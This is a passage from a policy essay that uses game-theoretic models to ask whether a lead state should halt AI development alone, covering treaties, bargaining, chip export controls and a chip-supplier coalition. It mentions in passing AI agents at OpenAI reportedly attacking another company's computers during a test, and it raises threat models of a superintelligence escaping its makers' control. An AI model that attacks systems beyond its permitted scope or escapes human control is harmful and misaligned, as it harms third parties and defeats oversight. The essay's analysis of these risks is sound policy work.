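The rival follows the leader's pause more readily when the loser keeps more of the prize. If the loser keeps 30 percent, so that W is 0.7, the rival joins once C exceeds 2.19 instead of 3.56. The rival also follows more readily when luck matters more, because cutting corners then improves its chances of winning less. With σ at 0.2 and W back at 1, the threshold for C is 1.57.

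Roussel and colleagues think that governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the safety institutes that governments later set up. This evidence shows more concern about AI, but we can't determine from it whether the Chinese government puts C at 1 or at 4, and the rival's response depends on that.

### A pause that can still win is not a halt

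In this model, a leader that pauses wins 62 percent of the time because it never stops developing AI. It loses only 0.15 of its lead by pausing, and one of the two states always builds superintelligence in the end. Pausing in the model is closer to careful development than to a halt in which companies may not train more capable models.

Suppose instead that the leader stops completely and the rival is certain to win. With C at 2, the leader gets nothing from the race and still faces a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, so its payoff is −0.30. Racing would give it 0.45. As long as winning is worth anything, halting is worse for the leader at every value of C, because the risk is 15 percent whether both states race or only the rival does.

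This changes if the halt makes the rival more careful. If the rival, with no one to outrun, took only a 5 percent risk, the leader would do better by halting once C exceeded about 7.5. *Racing to the Precipice* gives some reason to expect more care, since a team with a large lead can take more precautions and still stay ahead. But that reason would apply to the rival only after it had overtaken the leader, or once it was sure the leader would not restart.

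The model also has the states choose once and at the same time, but a leader's best choice can change if its lead shrinks after it halts. With C at 2, the leader in the example does better by racing once its lead falls below about 0.17, so a leader that was right to halt at 0.2 might soon want to resume racing.

### Prisoner's dilemma or problem of trust?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. If the AI race has this structure, halting alone only helps the rival. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out the conditions under which the race has this structure.

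In the model, two equal states each develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. Suppose coming first is worth 10 and coming second 2, and a state at the normal pace has a 30 percent chance of beating one that accelerates. Accelerating then raises a state's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 percent against a rival at the normal pace, and from 30 to 50 percent against a rival that accelerates. Coming first is worth 8 more than coming second, so accelerating is worth 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 in both cases.

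Accelerating also harms both states, because it makes AGI more dangerous. If that harm is below 1.6, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 1.6, each state prefers the normal pace as long as the other keeps to it. But a state never gains by holding back while its rival accelerates, since the rival's acceleration alone causes all of the harm. Abraham and colleagues thus reach the same result that the four-variable model gives for a complete halt.

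A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), argues that whether a state gains by holding back with a cautious rival depends on the chance that racing ends in doom. That chance must be at least 50 percent if doom is as bad as winning is good, but only 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) likewise found that the United States and China would sabotage each other in a simple version of the race, but that cooperation became possible after he added shared risks such as misalignment.

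In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the case for racing defeats itself. Its supporters assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states care most about survival. If so, a rival might attack before the leader finished. An AI that could defeat any army could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it, and the few people who controlled it could take over their own country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that winning the race would be much worse than a joint halt.

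In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the other gets 0. If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability p, it expects 10p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Restraint is better if p is above one ninth (about 11 percent). This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be far from perfect and still be enough. The threshold is sensitive to the payoffs, though. If racing alone were worth 9, p would have to exceed 50 percent.

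The models also show how mistrust can lead a state to race. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build superintelligence, even though it would gladly have accepted a joint halt.

In Katzke and Futerman's model, the states choose without seeing each other's choice. If the leader instead halted first and the rival could verify it, the rival would get a payoff of 10 for halting and 2 for racing, so it would halt too. Halting alone is then a sensible first move, provided the leader is right about the rival's preferences. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival would keep racing and the leader would fall behind.

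### When fear of being second brings AI forward

*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) models two equal states deciding when to deploy AGI. The longer they spend on safety research, the more likely the AGI is to be safe. The first to deploy takes all or most of the prize, but both suffer if the AI causes a catastrophe.

Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the state that deploys it first, costs 10 to deploy, and has an 80 percent chance of being safe. If it is unsafe, each state loses 500. The state that deploys first expects 80 − 100 − 10 = −30. The other expects −100, because it shares the risk but gains nothing. Each state would rather deploy first than let the other do so, although both would be better off if neither deployed. Tan calls the range of AGI values where this happens the suicide region. In this example, it runs from 12.5, above which being first is better than being second, to 137.5, above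 which deploying first has a positive expected payoff.

The size of the catastrophe does not affect the lower figure, because both states bear the same loss no matter who deploys. Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. He expects voluntary pauses to fail for the same reason.

This conclusion assumes that the rival would deploy the same AI at once if the leader held back. If the rival is months behind, a halt delays the first deployment and leaves more time for safety research. If that delay raised the chance of a safe outcome to 95 percent, the leader would lose 25 by coming second, compared with 30 by deploying now. A lone halt can therefore be rational even in a winner-takes-all race, if the rival uses the time to make its AI safer.

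Many people in the leading state would expect the rival to be less careful. Tan shows that this expectation makes fear of catastrophe a reason to hurry. If the leader thinks its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and the rival's has a 70 percent chance, being first is worth an extra 0.1 × 500 = 50, where 500 is the loss from a catastrophe. This extra value grows with the size of the loss.

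Sharing the prize weakens the motive to be first. If the state that came second kept 40 percent of the prize, the lower figure would rise from 12.5 to 62.5, and with equal shares the motive would disappear. But the commitment problem arises again, because the winner would have to honour the arrangement once it had AGI.

### Trading technology for restraint

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, consider a pact in which the leader continues its research and the rival stops. Both states build up knowledge through research, one discovery at a time, and any discovery might be transformative AI. Research also causes occasional accidents that hurt both. Under the pact, each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the rival an older one, so the gap between them stays constant. If either breaks the pact, both race from then on.

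The pact can fail because the gap between the leader and its rival is too small or too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. In one of their examples, a rival that is one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning. A leader that is three or more ahead would rather keep its discoveries, because the rival is unlikely to catch up. Both sides prefer the pact only when the gap is two discoveries. The effect arises when ordinary AI advances are valuable enough that the rival would do research no matter how far behind it was. If those advances are worth little, a distant rival gives up without a pact.

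A higher cost of losing the race can make the pact easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager cut that cost from 4 to 1 per period in the same example, the rival would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader was no longer afraid enough of losing to share anything.

Game models built for AI races do not include a halt by one side, but its effect on the gap is easy to work out. If the leader stops while the rival continues, the gap shrinks. The rival in the example has a 40 percent chance of a discovery in each period, so a gap of two becomes one after two and a half periods on average. At that point the rival no longer wants the pact. If the leader starts three ahead, a halt instead moves the gap into the range where a pact is possible, but a long halt shrinks the gap below that range.

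A leader that halts also runs out of discoveries to trade. The pact works because the leader replaces each discovery it gives away. If it has stopped research, a leader that is two discoveries ahead loses its lead after giving away two.

It is uncertain how fast a halt would erode a real lead. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) points out that a follower advances partly by learning from the leader, and has less to learn as the gap closes. If a third of China's progress came from learning from American models, and that third stopped entirely at the halt, China would take ten and a half months to close a seven-month gap. Since China could keep learning from existing American models for a while, the actual time would be somewhere between seven and ten and a half months.

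Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Several countries that could have built a bomb within a decade objected, and the final text promised them civilian nuclear technology. This fits the idea that a rival gets concessions when it is close enough to be a threat. It is less clear whether the trade worked, since some studies found that civilian help made countries more likely to seek weapons. The nuclear powers also kept the weapons they already had, so the treaty is weak evidence of what the leader in an AI race could get after stopping.

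Paying the rival money instead often fails in the model, because the leader's lead keeps growing until the leader no longer needs to pay. The rival foresees this and refuses. This problem would not arise if both states had halted.

### Where the models disagree

| Model | Is a lone halt ever rational? | What does the rival do? | What does near-equality do? | What is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
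| Armstrong and colleagues | The leader can only add safety | Stays behind if the lead is large enough | Raises the risk | Treaties and repeated choices |
| Roussel and colleagues | Yes, if it is only a slowdown | Races at a low C, pauses at a high one | Makes a joint pause possible but fragile | Reactions over time |
| Abraham and colleagues | Not against an accelerating rival | Depends on the shared cost | Assumed throughout | Unequal states |
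| Katzke and Futerman | Yes, if the rival is likely to follow | Halts if it trusts the leader | Deters attack but leaves no time for safety | Differences in strength |
| Tan | No | Deploys first | Assumed throughout | Time gained by a delay |
| Stafford and Trager | Not modelled | Closes the gap | Rules out the pact if the gap is too small | War and sabotage |

The models disagree about near-equality partly because they allow different choices. When teams can adjust their safety in small steps, a close rival forces the leader to keep cutting it. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) similarly found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead strongly affects who wins.

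When states can only race or pause, a moderate gap between them can be more dangerous than a larger gap or none. In the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, with σ at 0.1 and W at 1, equal states must race only if C is below 1.59. That threshold rises to 3.1 at a gap of 0.13 but is only 1.35 at a gap of 0.2. The middle gap is worst because the leader knows that its rival still has a good chance of overtaking it if it pauses. A halt that slowly erodes a lead of 0.2 could therefore take the two states through the most dangerous range before they reach equality.

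Researchers also disagree about whether states should know more about each other. Armstrong and colleagues found that the risk rises when teams know each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind knows how much safety to sacrifice. Stafford and Trager reply that in a race with many rounds, states need information to punish cheating, and that nobody yet knows exactly what it takes to build transformative AI.

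### Who gets what in the treaty?

None of these models derives how two states would divide the gains from a treaty. Stafford and Trager fix the exchange rate at one older discovery for each new one. Aarne and Petrie find that even a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning might join an equal treaty, and add that the state behind could offer concessions if the leader refused, but they do not work out how large those concessions would be. The claim that a leader loses concessions by halting therefore rests on the general models of Nash and Rubinstein.

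The two kinds of model can be combined. In the example with a gap of 0.2, a treaty under which both states pause gives the leader 0.88 and the rival 0.12, or 1 in total. If both would race without a treaty, the rival expects −0.20 from the race and would sign without compensation. If the leader would pause anyway, the rival expects 0.21 without a treaty and would sign only if it received at least 0.09 in compensation. If the states can compensate each other, the leader gets 0.82 under Nash's formula when the alternative is a race and 0.65 when the leader has already paused.

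Neither figure changes with C, because Nash's formula depends on the difference between the fallbacks and a catastrophe lowers both equally. C does determine whether the leader's threat to race is credible. If C is 1, the leader gets 0.60 by racing and 0.57 by pausing alone, so the threat is credible and the leader gets 0.17 less under the treaty if it pauses first. If C is 2, the leader would pause even without a treaty, and a rival that knows this would not have offered it 0.82.

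## What leverage does a leader keep after it halts?

A leader that would rather pause than race can't credibly threaten to race, so it gets worse terms under Nash's formula. But it still has other things to offer or threaten after it halts. Its companies keep their chips and data centres and can sell their existing models. Its government still decides who may buy advanced chips and can let development resume.

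These assets affect different terms in the formula for the leader's payoff, (V + d_L − d_R)/2. The table starts from a treaty worth 100 (V), a halted leader with a fallback of 10 (d_L), and a rival with a fallback of 40 (d_R).

| What the leader can still do | Leader's fallback | Rival's fallback | Treaty's value | Leader's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 40 | 100 | 35 | 65 |
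| Resume with part of its lead intact | 20 | 30 | 100 | 45 | 55 |
| Cut off the rival's chips | 10 | 20 | 100 | 45 | 55 |
| Sell the rival more chips under a treaty | 10 | 40 | 110 | 40 | 70 |

In the last row, the chips add 10 because they are worth 10 more to the rival than they cost the leader. Selling them under a treaty benefits both sides, while cutting them off helps the leader only at the rival's expense. Without a treaty, only the ability to resume leaves the leader better off in this example.

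A halt may also weaken the rival's outside option by itself. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slower American development would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

### Slowing down without losing the lead

The value of being able to resume depends on how much of the lead remains. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, treats the American lead as a limit on how far the United States can slow down. According to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, the essay argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. Amodei wrote it in September, after AI agents at OpenAI had attacked another company's computers during a test. He said that pacing does not mean halting, and proposed that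 outside evaluators work inside each AI company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of development, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". He would therefore use chip controls to protect the US lead rather than offer to relax them in return for a treaty.

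Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) estimates that tighter controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, and argues that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when that lead is large. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that the controls hold back, so it also has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

Whether the lead is long enough depends on how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but he estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks many years are necessary (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). If he is right, no likely American lead would be enough, and the United States would need an agreement with China.

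Amodei's November essay also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In the passage StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He calls the delay "very substantial".

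In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The figure is low because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Losing six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months, but losing three days would use up less than 2 percent. If the estimate is roughly right, the delay barely weakens the American bargaining position. For the same reason, Beijing can learn little from the delay about how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are, since a company that saw no danger could easily accept losing three days.

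Another of Amodei's proposals would cause a longer delay. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which would cause a delay of about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress.

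Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then negotiate and resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race. In Rubinstein's model, a leader that can resume without leaving the talks keeps most of its bargaining power. But under Lifland's condition, Beijing could keep the United States halted by continuing to talk and hiding its intentions, while the American lead shrank. A fixed date for resuming would give Beijing less reason to stall.

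### Threatening to throttle the rival

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that to get a mutual deal, the United States must be prepared to put pressure on China's fallback by threatening to throttle its AI development, which means slowing it deliberately. The obvious way to do this is to restrict China's access to chips and rented computing power.

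Suppose a treaty freezing both countries' AI at its present level would give the leader 70 and the rival 30. A rival that expects 40 without a treaty will refuse. If throttling cut that 40 to 20, the rival would gain by accepting even this deal, but Goldstein and Salib assume that China would still reject permanent inferiority. The threat of throttling is more useful for obtaining a treaty that leaves China a way to catch up, because China would then be more likely to stay in second place if it refused than if it signed.

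Goldstein and Salib have a mutual slowdown in mind, but a leader that had already halted could make the same threat. It might even need the threat more, because the halt would have improved the rival's fallback.

In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), they had already called international collaboration the rational American response to China's progress in AI. A forum post by alesziegler starts from a similar premise, that neither country will accept a subordinate position, but concludes that an equal ceiling on both countries' capabilities is much more likely than a deal that keeps one of them behind. It also opposes chip controls because they reduce China's incentive to avoid military aggression.

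A threat to cut off chips counts for less if the leader would act only after the talks collapsed. When the risk of breakdown and the rate at which both sides discount the future are each 10 percent a year, only half of each side's fallback (its payoff after a breakdown) counts. A threat to lower the rival's fallback by 20 gains the leader 5 instead of 10. A cut-off that starts during the talks and continues if they fail counts in full. The leader therefore gets better terms by restricting chips first and offering to stop, but this is also more likely to end the talks.

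### Would the leader carry out the threat?

Suppose the talks fail and the rival keeps racing. Cutting off its chips might be worth 8 to the leader, because it slows the rival down, but reduce the leader's payoff by 3 through lost sales and retaliation. The leader would gain overall, so its threat to cut off the chips is credible. If the rival instead signs a treaty and slows down, the cut-off might be worth only 1 to the leader, less than it would lose, so it would prefer to sell the chips. The threat works only if the rival believes that the leader will cut it off if it refuses to sign and keep selling if it signs. If the rival expects to be cut off either way, the threat gives it no reason to sign.

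Chinese reactions suggest that many in Beijing expect this. China's foreign ministry called Amodei's September appeal "fearmongering", according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026). In the state-run Global Times, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reported the view of Chinese experts that containing China is a shared goal of Americans who want to slow down and those who don't. Amodei's wish to keep the export controls whatever China agrees to would seem to confirm their view.

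Public scorn is weak evidence of what Beijing would accept in private, because a state that wants better terms has a reason to look uninterested. Singer, one of the two Carnegie Endowment researchers interviewed in that piece, thinks the reaction probably reflects current geopolitics and may change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), however, rates China's willingness to make and keep robust international commitments on AI as low.

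American conduct gives China some reason to doubt that the United States would carry out the threat. In August 2025 the Trump administration allowed the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD to resume selling advanced AI chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). By December it had also approved sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200. *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (The National Interest, 2025) objected that the United States got little in return and attributed the change to fear of trade disruption. In January the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) found that the administration had effectively paused new competitive measures against China.

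The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule against renting American computing power to Chinese developers abroad suggests the opposite, since the department issued it days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. But in *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, Rhodium Group still expects fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House to keep the United States from committing to either strict controls or open sales.

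China can retaliate by restricting its own exports. *Strategic Stalemates* (Liu and Lee, 2026) describes how China answered American chip restrictions with export curbs on critical minerals, which chipmakers need. In the example above, the leader's threat would not be credible if retaliation raised the cost of a cut-off from 3 to 10. If the leader carried out the threat anyway and both sides' fallbacks fell by the same amount, the terms of a treaty would stay the same. A halted leader might be somewhat less vulnerable to retaliation because it would not need as many new chips for larger training runs, but its other industries would still need the minerals.

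### How long would the threat last?

For now, China makes few advanced chips of its own. Estimates collected by the Hudson Institute put Huawei's output of AI computing capacity in 2026 at 1 to 2 percent of American production. Anthropic cites figures that put Huawei at 4 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* puts Huawei's newest chips at less than 1 percent of what its American competitors produce. These figures do not all measure the same thing, but they all indicate that China will depend on foreign computing power for some time.

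Rhodium Group estimated how much American policy could change the gap in computing power between the United States and Chinese companies. In its looser scenario, Chinese companies rent American computing power through large US cloud providers. In the stricter one, which is close to throttling, the United States enforces its controls on rental and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table gives US computing power as a multiple of what Chinese companies could use.

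| | Looser policy | Stricter policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 | 12 |
| 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 5 | 17 |
| 2030, if it grows quickly | 3 | 5 |

If the American total is the same in both scenarios, the stricter policy would leave China with about 58 percent as much computing power in 2027 as the looser one would. In 2030 the figure would be 29 percent if Chinese production grew slowly and 60 percent if it grew quickly. By these estimates, the threat would still matter in 2030 even if China's chip industry did well.

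These multiples are a poorer guide to a race in which the leader has stopped, because the rival then only has to pass the level at which the leader halted. Having fewer chips delays this but doesn't prevent it. China would need seven to ten and a half months to close a seven-month gap, or 14 to 21 months if throttling halved its speed. The longer estimate is probably too optimistic for the leader, because Chinese companies have stayed within a year of the frontier with a fraction of the computing power, and halving their supply might not halve their progress.

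Throttling may also lose its effect sooner by encouraging China to replace American chips. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes an old dispute between those who would keep American technology at home and those who fear that strict controls create competitors. Jensen Huang, who negotiated the 2025 chip deal for Nvidia, makes the second argument. A 2026 commentary in Lawfare likewise argues that restrictions strengthen the Chinese incentives they are meant to curb. Anthropic replies that China's drive for self-sufficiency began years before the controls and has made little progress in the hardest parts of chipmaking.

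Beijing's own policy complicates both arguments. According to The National Interest, China did not want the H200s, but AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* cites reports that Chinese companies ordered more than two million of them. The companies may well want chips that their government would rather they did without. If Beijing is willing to forgo American chips to become self-reliant, a threat to withhold them will affect its terms less than the companies' shortage suggests.

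### A coalition that controls the chips

Other countries could also undermine a halt by continuing development. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence and argues that it could work even if some countries didn't join. MIRI expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction.

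The proposal relies on the small number of companies that can make advanced chips. American companies design most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that etch the smallest circuits. Two Korean companies and one American company dominate the market for the memory the chips need. A coalition that included the United States, China and their close allies could deny chips to everyone else. Members would also gather their own chips in monitored data centres, so that outsiders could not secretly rent them, and would forbid their citizens from helping with banned research abroad.

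The coalition would lower the fallback of countries that stayed outside and increase what they could gain by joining. Outsiders would face import bans on their AI services, trade restrictions and, if they approached superintelligence, sabotage. Members could use the coalition's data centres for beneficial purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Existing chips wear out and become obsolete, so an outsider's supply would gradually shrink. But better algorithms would reduce the number of chips needed, which is why the MIRI team wants to start soon.

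This solves the problem of third parties but assumes that China joins. The MIRI team itself considers a halt by the leading country alone "most likely insufficient", because the country in second place would catch up and continue. To persuade a state with many chips to join, the team suggests economic incentives first and sanctions if those fail. But most of the chip supply chain runs through the United States and its allies, so China would depend on them for chips even as a member. If Goldstein and Salib are right about permanent second place, China would want a share of control over the supply chain in the bargain.

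The agreement is also meant to reduce what a state would gain from breakout. A state that withdrew would have 12 months to help disable its large data centres, and would remain subject to sanctions, cyberattacks and the seizure of its hardware if it raced. These penalties are plausible against a small state, but seizing chips from the United States or China is much less plausible because both have nuclear weapons.

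Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a coalition that would use chips in a similar way for a different purpose. Democracies would continue to develop AI, share chips with one another, deny them to adversaries and try to make membership attractive enough that others joined. China could join only by meeting the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. Such a coalition would protect the lead, but it could also convince Beijing that slowing down would gain it nothing.

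### How chip controls shift power

Chip controls affect how quickly power shifts as well as the terms of a treaty. If the leader restricts its rival's access to chips and keeps racing, its lead grows faster. Bauschard warns that China could see an overwhelming American lead as a sign that its time to act is running out, and cites a 2025 FP Analytics report which suggested that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before the advantage became durable.

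Throttling combined with a halt could have the opposite effect. In the earlier example, a halt alone let the rival's chance of prevailing jump from 40 to 70 percent. If throttling held that chance to 45 percent, just below the level at which the leader would prefer to act, the leader could wait. It would still lose ground each year, but slowly enough for the two states to keep adjusting their deal.

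The same difficulty arises when the leader offers chips in exchange for a treaty. Rhodium Group estimates that moving from the stricter policy to the looser one would multiply China's computing power in 2030 by between 1.7 and 3.4. The extra computing power would make the offer valuable to China, but China could also use it in a breakout.

Suppose both states have halted and the treaty gives the leader 60 percent of the prize each year. The leader can tolerate a breakout that would raise the rival's chance of prevailing from 40 percent to up to about 42 percent. The rival then offers the leader 80 percent of the prize in return for chips, which would raise that limit to about 44 percent. If the chips would let the rival reach 45 percent by breaking out, the sale would leave the leader worse off, because it would then have a reason to act before the rival does. The leader would foresee this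 and refuse to deliver the chips.

If the leader delivered chips to Chinese data centres, China wouldn't have to trust the leader's later promises, but the leader couldn't recover the chips if China cheated. If the leader instead rented out computing power in data centres it controlled, it could end access at once if China cheated. China would then have to trust the leader not to end access for some other reason once Chinese companies depended on it.

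A treaty could combine the two by delivering a limited number of chips and renting out the rest of the computing power. AI Frontiers argues that the United States should judge chip sales by their effect on its relative advantage, which depends on quantity as well as quality. A cap on deliveries would apply this reasoning by limiting quantity. The leader could also offer tariff cuts or market access, which would contribute much less directly to the rival's AI. Any chips it delivered would lose much of their value within a few years, so a mistake would matter less unless China had learned to make its own by then.
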